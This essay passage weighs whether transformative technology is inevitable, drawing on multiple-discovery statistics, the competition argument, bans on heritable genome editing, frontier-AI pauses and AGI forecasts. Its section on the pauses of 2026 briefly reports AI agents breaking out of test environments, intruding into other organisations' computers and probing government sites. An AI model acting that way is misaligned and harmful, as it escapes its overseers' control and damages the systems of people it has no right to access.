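Kelly also reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many people had made each discovery. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, which appears when many rare events happen independently and at random. Kelly infers that inventors are almost interchangeable. But the same pattern also has an implication that fits his view less well, as a simple model shows.

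### Apples that nobody picks

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and take hold of one at random. The chance that a given person misses a given apple is 0.999, so the chance that everybody misses it is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

About 368 apples therefore stay on the tree, 368 go to exactly one picker, and 264 go to two or more. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had also collected 264 multiple discoveries, so the two sets are easy to compare.

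| Number of people | Apples in Price's model | Discoveries collected by Merton and Barber |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits well for two, three and four people, although it doesn't make any apple inevitable. One would expect a long list of multiple discoveries even if people had missed more than a third of what they could have found. Nobody can list the missed discoveries in the top row, so the evidence that Ogburn, Thomas and Kelly collected looks more conclusive than it is.

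Fewer apples are missed if people keep picking. If the 1,000 pickers return for a second round, about 135 apples remain, even though the pickers waste most of their reaches on places already stripped. After three rounds 50 remain, and after seven, less than one on average. Price's model thus supports the view that people will eventually find nearly everything within reach if research continues, which is also the condition in Bostrom's completion conjecture. The model gives no reason to think that they must find any particular thing soon.

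The model goes wrong in the bottom row, where Merton and Barber found four times as many discoveries by five or more people as it predicts, presumably because some apples are bigger and attract more pickers. Suppose that 100 conspicuous apples attract an average of five pickers each, and that the other 500 pickers spread themselves over the remaining 900 apples. On average, the pickers miss fewer than one of the conspicuous apples and more than 500 of the others.

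Modern data look much like this. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count all the ideas in a field, not just the famous coincidences. In a 1966 survey, over 60 per cent of scientists said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project. From the second figure, Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. That is consistent with the first figure, since a scientist who completed forty projects at that risk would have a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases.

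If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of occurring to someone else, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. For an important idea with a 10 per cent chance each year, that figure falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main course of science is robust but its finer details are not. Proteins that several teams had studied attracted more interest, and papers on them averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

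When war or politics separated scientists, their research diverged. Scientists on opposite sides in the First World War began to study different subjects within a year or two. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, got help from a Soviet colleague, because Soviet mathematicians had worked on such problems and Americans had not.

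AI is about as obvious a target for inventors as a technology can be. Many companies in several countries are trying to build systems that can do any job, and if one team misses a feasible method, another will probably find it. The first step of Mechanize's argument is therefore fairly safe for AI as long as so many people keep looking.

### The Aztecs and the Spanish

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had developed separately from Europeans for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, the number zero, money, monumental buildings, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

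Some of these parallels are striking, but zero is a poor example because Europeans learned of it from Arab mathematicians, who had learned of it from India. The list also leaves out the differences that decided the Spanish conquest. The Spanish had steel, gunpowder, horses and ocean-going ships, while nobody in the Americas had learned to smelt iron. A visitor in 1519 could have concluded that societies converge on cities and taxes, but not that they reach the same technologies at around the same time.

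Kelly has better data on the order of inventions. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that people made independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. For the 22 that also appeared in the Americas, the correlation across all four regions was 0.85. So the order is far from arbitrary, though some of it is logically necessary, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. But Troeng included only innovations that had appeared in all three regions, so the correlation doesn't show how many appeared in only one.

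Drago replies with examples of technologies that societies could have used but did not, such as the wheel in ancient Mexico. He argues that a lack of draught animals does not explain why nobody there built carts, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Maya had built a nearly straight road over sixty miles long. He adds that the Greeks built a geared astronomical computer that nobody matched for well over a thousand years, and that the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for almost two thousand years.

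The determinist's best answer is that carts did reach Mexico, and that engineers eventually built better computers and concrete. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always say that a missing technology will arrive later. He also points out that Mexico got carts from outsiders, so the example shows that technologies spread, not that every society would invent them. He is right if the claim is that societies develop the same technologies in the same order. But a delay of a thousand years is little evidence against the weaker claim that somebody, somewhere, will eventually develop them, and that claim is enough to support a prediction of transformation that gives no date.

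### When rivals leave no choice

Even if someone is bound to discover how to build a technology, people might decide not to build it. Mechanize's founders admit that societies have restrained some technologies, and they explain when restraint works. Americans could limit nuclear power because coal, gas and dams generated electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is harder for the founders to explain. They say that its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

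The political scientist Allan Dafoe had given a more general account in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that military and economic competition can force societies onto a path even if nobody wants to follow it. Societies differ in their technologies and in how they organise around them. Some combinations make a society richer or stronger in war, and it then conquers its rivals, outgrows them or frightens them into copying it. After enough time, only the combinations that bring power remain. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism.

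The theory also implies that technology is easier to resist when competition is weak, or when a technology adds little to wealth or military strength. Dafoe thinks that scholars who stress choice and scholars who stress necessity can both be right, because they study different scales. A historian who studies the first years of a single invention will find accidents, arguments and alternatives that people could have chosen, but over several centuries and across a whole continent, competition has time to remove most of those alternatives.

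Japan illustrates both halves of the theory. In the late sixteenth century, Japanese warlords used huge numbers of guns. After the Tokugawa shoguns pacified the country and cut off most foreign contact, gunsmiths made few guns and hardly improved them for two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and by the 1870s a new government was building railways and a conscript army. Bostrom's singleton would have no outside rivals to push it to change.

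Nuclear weapons only partly fit the theory, because competition made them hard to abolish but did not make every country that could build them do so. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but over sixty years later only nine do. The number of warheads has fallen to about 12,000, a sixth of its Cold War peak. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the wars on its borders were ending. A determinist can fairly reply that countries such as West Germany and Japan had a substitute in the United States' promise to defend them, and that none of the great powers has disarmed.

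The founders' other examples are all failures of control. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s and gave up within five years. A commenter on Kulveit's post offers silk as a counterexample. China kept silk-making secret from the West for at least three centuries, although silk brought enormous wealth and every trading partner had a reason to steal the method. The commenter grants that secrets were easier to keep then.

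The founders' three examples of failure were also all attempts by one government, or a few allied ones, to control something their rivals were free to use. Dafoe's theory predicts that such attempts will fail. It applies much less to rules that all the main competitors accept, such as the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Every country has now joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and nearly all production has ended, partly because chemical companies could make substitutes.

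### Making a substitute

Drago's strongest argument is that if societies can restrain a technology when they have a substitute, they might create one on purpose. Governments subsidised solar and wind power when they were still more expensive than fossil fuels, manufacturers learned to make panels and turbines more cheaply, and solar and wind now compete on price. Drago wants developers to do the same for AI that helps people work. He expects high demand for it, since workers will pay for tools that keep them employed.

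He also argues that people chose to speed up AI itself. Google published the design behind today's language models but did not profit most from it, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars pledged by donors who expected no return. If such decisions brought AI forward by decades, as Drago believes, its timing was never fixed. Barnett and colleagues could accept this, because they claim only that delaying AI cannot prevent it.

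Mechanize's example of the cleaner is a better reply to the comparison with solar power. Solar panels can replace a coal plant completely because they produce the same electricity, whereas AI that helps a worker still needs the worker. If a tool lets one cleaner do the work of ten, each room still takes a tenth of the labour it did before, and an employer who cares only about cost will switch to a robot as soon as it is cheaper than that labour. Drago concedes that assistance may not stay competitive in every task forever. He hopes to slow the change for long enough to give people other sources of income, such as AI systems they own.

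This dispute is about who will do the work, and it affects the chance of transformation less than it might seem. Drago expects that the systems he prefers could cure cancer and produce explosive growth. If he is right, humanity could avoid full automation and still become posthuman.

### Decisive moments

Ilija Lichkovski, from the AI safety group AISIG, objects that Mechanize's founders ignore how much can depend on a few people at a few moments. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. Lichkovski thinks that many such moments, each with large effects, make the possible paths of history diverge rather than converge. He adds that someone in the Middle Ages could have argued just as confidently that feudalism was the natural order.

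His colleague senyakk gives the best answer in *Human agency at stake*, arguing that accidents decide when and where a technology takes off, but people eventually adopt a better solution to a lasting need. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it did not transform their society, partly because Chinese has thousands of characters. Today computers handle Chinese text as easily as any other. Cornelius Drebbel built a submarine in 1620, and navies eventually found a use for submarines in war, though it took almost two centuries.

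This argument works for delays but not for the Petrov case, because a nuclear war might have ended the process instead of diverting it. senyakk allows for this, writing that automation will come unless a cataclysm destroys humanity or returns it to the Stone Age. That exception makes the claim conditional on survival, like most of the others in this field. Lichkovski is therefore right to reject the word "inevitable", but has not shown that transformation is unlikely.

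Kulveit disputes a different assumption, that humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is now. He accepts that humanity does not yet act much like a single agent, but he sees a trend towards civilisation acting more deliberately. A civilisation that could act on its intentions, he argues, could choose which technologies to develop. One commenter answers that the trend is wishful thinking, and that even if it exists, the change would take 100 to 500 years, while AI is a problem of the next 10 to 50.

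The commenter's objection is strong against hopes of stopping AI soon. It is much weaker as a defence of inevitability, because a claim about the whole future also has to cover the next 500 years. Still, a well-coordinated humanity might choose to be transformed. It might decide to end ageing and then do it, and Kulveit's argument would be no evidence against that.

### Whether one person's choice matters

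Mechanize's founders conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation themselves "or to wait for others to initiate it". Many people who hear such arguments go further and conclude that it makes no difference what they do, since the technology is coming anyway.

In *Historical Inevitability* (1954), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin examined the belief that vast impersonal forces determine what people do. He argued that if we really held this belief, we would have to stop praising and blaming people, and historians would have to write in a language that hardly anyone could use consistently. He claimed only to have shown how much we would have to give up to live by determinism, not to have refuted it. He also suspected that people like such theories because they relieve them of responsibility.

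A forecast about society does not require determinism of this kind. An insurance company can predict fairly accurately how many burglaries a city will have next year, even though each burglar is responsible for the ones he commits. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues could be right that some company will automate most jobs, but that would not mean anyone had to work for Mechanize. Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" to the excuse of following orders.

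The founders do not believe that their choices make no difference. If they did, they would have no reason to hire anyone. Drago compares them to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The comparison is slightly unfair, because someone can consistently think that an event is inevitable but that its date is not fixed. In the discussion under Kulveit's post, Barnett says he wants to speed up AI because earlier medical breakthroughs could save billions of lives. But if a few years matter that much for the benefits, they also matter for the harms, because going faster leaves society less time to prepare. In *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger keller, who calls himself a technological determinist, objects for this reason to builders who present themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

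How an inevitable change happens can matter as much as when it happens. keller argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but that Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. A commenter on Kulveit's post makes the same point by noting that a car will stop whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

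The claim that one person or company can do little still has some merit. Suppose that ten companies are each trying to build AI that can replace workers, and that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2 per cent. If one company withdraws, the chance falls only to 96.0 per cent, and perhaps by less, since the others may hire its engineers. Each company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would hardly change the outcome, even though the chance would fall to zero if all ten withdrew and nobody replaced them.

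Competitors may be able to avoid together an outcome that none of them could realistically prevent alone. Mechanize's argument from competition supports only the claim that no competitor can realistically prevent automation alone. To show that automation is inevitable for humanity as a whole, the founders would also have to show that the competitors cannot agree to stop and that no government or group of governments can make them.

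## Two attempts to hold technology back: human genome editing and frontier AI

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person's descendants inherit the change. Most governments that have a policy on it forbid it. Somatic editing changes a patient's other cells, so its effects end with the patient. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI systems, has faced much weaker restraint. Researchers have called for a ban on superintelligence, and in 2026 several companies briefly stopped some of their own work. Mechanize's founders say that no society can permanently refuse a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. These two cases partly test that claim, since either technology might transform people.

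### He Jiankui and the laws against editing embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and the aim was to make the girls resistant to it. He Jiankui targeted CCR5, a gene that HIV normally needs to infect cells, using CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

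The announcement came just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers' statement that the risks were "too great to permit clinical trials of germline editing at this time" and that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway toward such trials". Even during the scandal, they objected to the timing but did not rule out edited children permanently.

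On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). The court also convicted two colleagues and confirmed that a third edited baby had been born. It found that the three had flouted regulations in pursuit of "fame and profit", according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*.

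Chinese guidelines already prohibited such work in 2018, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, but one determined scientist ignored them. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports that China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The scientist has served his sentence and returned to gene-editing research without government support, according to a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely that Foong (2025) reported in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

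In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough count of national rules. They surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy-five of these prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. Two of the researchers work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on the issue. The group concluded in its press statement, *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, that a global agreement "could be within reach".

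That is a fair reading of the trend, but the count leaves large gaps. Thirty-one of the 106 countries had no clear prohibition, and the survey did not cover roughly ninety others. The policies also differ in strength, because the researchers counted guidelines and professional codes as well as laws. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* describes global governance as fragmented and largely voluntary. In 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a framework and a review within three years, but no review had appeared by the end of 2025.

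In December 2025, Japan's guideline forbade researchers to implant an edited embryo, but they faced no penalty for doing so, according to the country's science and technology agency (JST, 2025). In July 2026, parliament passed a law setting a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen, as Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reported. Basic research on embryos remains legal if scientists submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days. The ban takes effect in July 2027, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*.

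In the United States, Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve clinical trials, from considering any experiment that would produce a genetically edited child. Legislators have attached this rule to yearly spending bills since 2015, so it would lapse if they failed to renew it in any year.

### A ten-year moratorium and the companies that want to end the ban

In May 2025 three organisations representing the makers and users of gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that nobody can yet show the technique is safe, that there is no ethical consensus, and that few patients need it. The organisations want governments to strengthen their prohibitions, and they want to deny funding, equipment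 and materials to anyone who goes ahead anyway. They repeated the call in November 2025, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies entering the field.

The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. The organisations' members sell or develop somatic therapies, and the organisations say that a premature attempt to edit embryos could damage the whole field's credibility. They therefore have a reason to exaggerate the dangers, but it also means that an industry with money and expertise has a reason to restrain those who would edit embryos.

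Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best-funded of the new companies. It has raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials. But Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, citing reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Independent, says Preventive has considered early research in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates.

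A second company, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* also names Bootstrap Bio among the start-ups that want to edit embryos for pregnancies. According to Undark, around 100 scientists, investors and interested parents met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss such plans. In a talk there, the physicist Stephen Hsu predicted that historians would highlight the meeting when studying how "humans seized control of their own evolution".

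Origin is doing more modest work. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry harmful mutations and test which editing tools can correct them. So far, Tie is trying to change the law rather than evade it, by collecting evidence that she hopes will persuade Congress to lift its ban.

### How much of the delay is due to the law

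Nobody has publicly reported another edited baby since He Jiankui's experiment. The laws may be part of the reason, but the technique is also unsafe, and few couples need it.

CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos are bad at repairing such breaks. In an experiment by the Columbia University biologist Dieter Egli, about half the embryos failed to repair one gene, and some lost the entire chromosome carrying it. Egli told The New York Times that the consequences were "absolutely catastrophic" (Zimmer, 2026).

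Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter of DNA and nicks only one strand. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared it with CRISPR-Cas9 on the same two genes. After CRISPR-Cas9 editing, 17 of 48 attempts to copy the targeted stretch of DNA produced nothing, a sign that it was badly damaged or missing. After base editing, every attempt produced a copy of normal length, and the targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells the team examined.

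This removes perhaps the worst danger but leaves others. Seven of nine embryos were mosaic, meaning their cells did not all carry the same edit. In one set of 77 cells, 61 per cent had the change in both copies of the gene, 23 per cent in one copy and 16 per cent in neither. A clinic would find this hard to detect because it normally tests a few cells from the embryo's outer layer, while the fetus grows from the inner cells. One of the editors also altered DNA in the wrong places, at the worst site almost as often as at its target. Jerabek and colleagues call clinical use "premature". When *Nature* published the study in September, Jerabek said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that many questions about safety remained.

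Demand is weak for a different reason. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already create several embryos by IVF, test them and implant a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a harmful dominant mutation, each embryo has an even chance of not inheriting it. With five embryos, the chance that at least one is free of the mutation is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent. Testing is no help only when every embryo would be affected, for instance because both parents have the same recessive disease. Children born with some conditions can also have somatic treatment, such as the gene-editing therapies that regulators have already approved for sickle cell disease.

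The 97 per cent overstates how well testing works in practice, because a healthy embryo often fails to become a baby. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to it. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel, which become cancerous if doctors do not remove them. After several rounds of IVF the couple had one healthy embryo, and that pregnancy ended in miscarriage. Safe editing might have given them more embryos to try. Jerabek and colleagues accept that editing may have merit for this purpose. The medical need is certainly small, but *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) overstates the case a little when it gives "lack of medical need" as a reason for waiting another ten years.

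Demand for enhancement could be far larger. Some companies already screen embryos for traits such as height and IQ. The gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov told NPR that the new firms are really in the business of "baby improvement", which Tie denies on behalf of Origin. But enhancement is also much harder. Madsen Pirie writes in the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies* that intelligence and longevity depend on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect. He expects parents to select embryos long before anyone edits them for such traits.

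Correcting one harmful gene gives a child an ordinary life. To produce the minds or lifespans on Bostrom's list, doctors would probably have to change a great many genes safely, and nobody knows how. The present laws therefore mostly hold back a treatment for a small number of families, and have not yet had to hold back anything that could transform humanity.

The bans seem to have some effect. Technical difficulty does not stop people who are willing to risk a bad result, as He Jiankui was, and many fertility laboratories could attempt what he did. None has announced a birth since, which is some evidence that prison and professional disgrace deter people, though a clinic that broke the law would have good reason to keep quiet. The companies' behaviour is better evidence. If the bans made no difference, Origin would not need to lobby Congress and Preventive would not need to look abroad.

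Pirie thinks the bans will fail. He writes that the question is "not whether, but when", and that "since we can't stop it, we might as well embrace it". He argues that if Britain bans editing, rich parents will fly to Singapore. The law professor Alta Charo has a similar fear, which she calls "genome-editing tourism". But tourism only shows that people can get around a national ban. It requires at least one country that allows the treatment, and in 2020 Baylis and colleagues found none that explicitly did.

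The bans may also weaken because many of their supporters rest their case on safety, which is improving. Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the organisations behind the moratorium, said that scientists lack the tools to make editing safe "for at least the next 10 years". Someone who accepts a ban on those grounds has no reason to keep it once the tools exist. Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University who welcomed the Japanese law, said in *Nature Medicine* that new evidence or changing ethical views might justify reviewing it.

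### Calls to stop building superintelligence

With AI, by contrast, researchers asked for a prohibition before any government had one. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Because the prohibition would end once these conditions were met, they are demanding a long delay rather than permanent renunciation.

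The same group had made a smaller request in March 2023, asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. By July 2026, the title of another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, referred to the speed of development.

Companies have weakened some promises to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not make a system adequately safe, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But if every developer adopted this rule, nobody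 would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer and autumn, mostly after AI agents broke out of their test environments or into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for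 several weeks.

In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). The company gave no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). Meta also delayed a model, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

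The companies gave something up by making these decisions, so competition did not always force them to continue. But a company also has selfish reasons to stop using software it cannot control, and each one stopped only its own work. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run restarted. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Some projects were late, but it is hard to find a period when the whole industry stopped.

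Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more general slowdown on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. As the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

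Only the second step would answer Mechanize's argument, because it would let competitors do together what none of them wants to do alone. Neither company's commitment covers that step. An evaluator can tell the public how dangerous a system is, but this will slow nothing down unless somebody acts on the information.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government could impose a slowdown on most of the leading AI companies, but President Trump has said he will not (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). On the same day, 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026).

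China regulates particular uses of AI, and in July 2026 it introduced rules for services that imitate human companions. But it also wants AI to spread quickly. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular discussions, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In its own statement, China calls the discussions simply an AI dialogue. Such a channel might help prevent a crisis, and arms-control agreements have sometimes started with less. But neither government has proposed that both countries stop building more capable systems.

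### Why one technology has been easier to restrain

The two cases differ in almost every condition that might make restraint easier or harder.

| Condition | Heritable genome editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Low | Extremely high |
| Commercial advantage | Small at present | Very large |
| Military advantage | None for about twenty years | Immediate |
| Ease of verification | Hard, because an edited child looks like any other | Data centres are easy to find, but their use is not |
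| Number of actors | Many laboratories could try | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Duration of restraint | No announced birth since the 2018 experiment | Weeks, except for one open-ended pause |

Frontier AI should be easier to control than genome editing because it costs far more to develop. The editing companies claim that a treatment might cost as little as $5,000 if the law changed, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). They are promoting a product that does not exist, but a clinic could afford to try even at $100,000, twenty times their estimate. In AI, hardly anyone can compete with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to a Tom's Hardware report that year.

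AI also has fewer actors to watch, which helps a ban to hold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 laboratories could edit an embryo and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of breaking a ban. The chance that all of them obeyed it for a year would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If five AI companies each had a one-in-ten chance per year of breaking an agreement, the chance that all five kept it for a year would be 59 per cent, even though each company would be a hundred times as likely to break it as each laboratory.

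It is harder to compare how well restrictions on the two technologies could be verified. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so inspectors could find it from satellite images or power bills. They could not tell from outside whether its chips were training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions. Better software also lets developers do more with the same chips, so smaller sites would gradually come to matter. Genome editing leaves even less evidence. If a doctor changed one letter of DNA to a version that many people carry naturally, an inspector would need the parents' DNA as well as the child's to notice the change. Even then, a rare natural mutation could explain it.

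AI looks at least as easy to restrain as genome editing on these three conditions, yet governments have restrained editing far more. The most likely explanation is that people would give up more by restraining AI. An edited child takes about twenty years to become a soldier or an engineer, and families can use embryo testing and somatic therapies in the meantime. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and no army will overlook that. Dafoe's theory of competition would predict this pattern. Still, with only two cases, we cannot separate the influence of money and power from their other differences, such as the old public horror of eugenics.

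A ban on human genome editing could delay a transformation by that route for generations even if some clinics broke it. About 130 million babies are born each year, so 10,000 secretly edited children a year would account for fewer than one birth in ten thousand. A ban on superintelligence, however, would have to be almost perfect, because if Chalmers and Good are right, a single system could be enough to start the process.

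Both cases count against the idea that technology arrives on a fixed schedule. China could have legalised He's work after 2018, and other clinics might then have copied it. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Because people chose otherwise, some things are happening later than they could have. The length of the delay is uncertain, especially for AI, where a rival may reach the same point first.

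Almost nobody has attempted to refuse either technology permanently. The moratorium would last ten years, the prohibition on superintelligence would end when its conditions were met, and the American rule on embryos must be renewed every year. A later parliament could repeal a law such as Japan's. Even the oldest of these restraints has lasted only a short time compared with the thousands of years that Bostrom thinks a plateau would have to last.

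Laplace's rule, which gave the odds of another successful transition in computing, also applies here. After eight years without another announced birth, it puts the chance that the ninth year passes without one at 9/10. The chance of a further hundred such years is 9/109, or about 8 per cent. This calculation uses only the number of years without an announced birth, and nothing else we know about the subject. Governments might make the laws stricter, as Japan has done, which would make 8 per cent too low. But base editing has already solved one of the worst safety problems of 2018, and if more are solved, legislators will have to decide whether they had any objection besides the risk.

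## What forecasters say the chances are

People who know a field can weigh its technology, money and politics, which Laplace's rule leaves out. Researchers have been asking such people for probabilities for more than a decade. Most of the questions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can do, and few are about changes to human life.

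### Eighty per cent before 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. The panel also includes about 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May.

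The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median answer was 80 per cent for both experts and superforecasters.

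The forecasters then estimated when this would happen, if it happened at all. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

The experts' median answers imply about a 40 per cent chance (half of 80 per cent) that AGI will exist by 2050, not 50 per cent. The same multiplication gives about 20 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent in the late 2050s and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

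The panel was also predicting a verdict, which may not match the facts. Even experts looking at the same systems can disagree about whether AGI exists. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed and 3.9 per cent, or four people, said that nobody could ever build it. The Romanian site Playtech covered the poll in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

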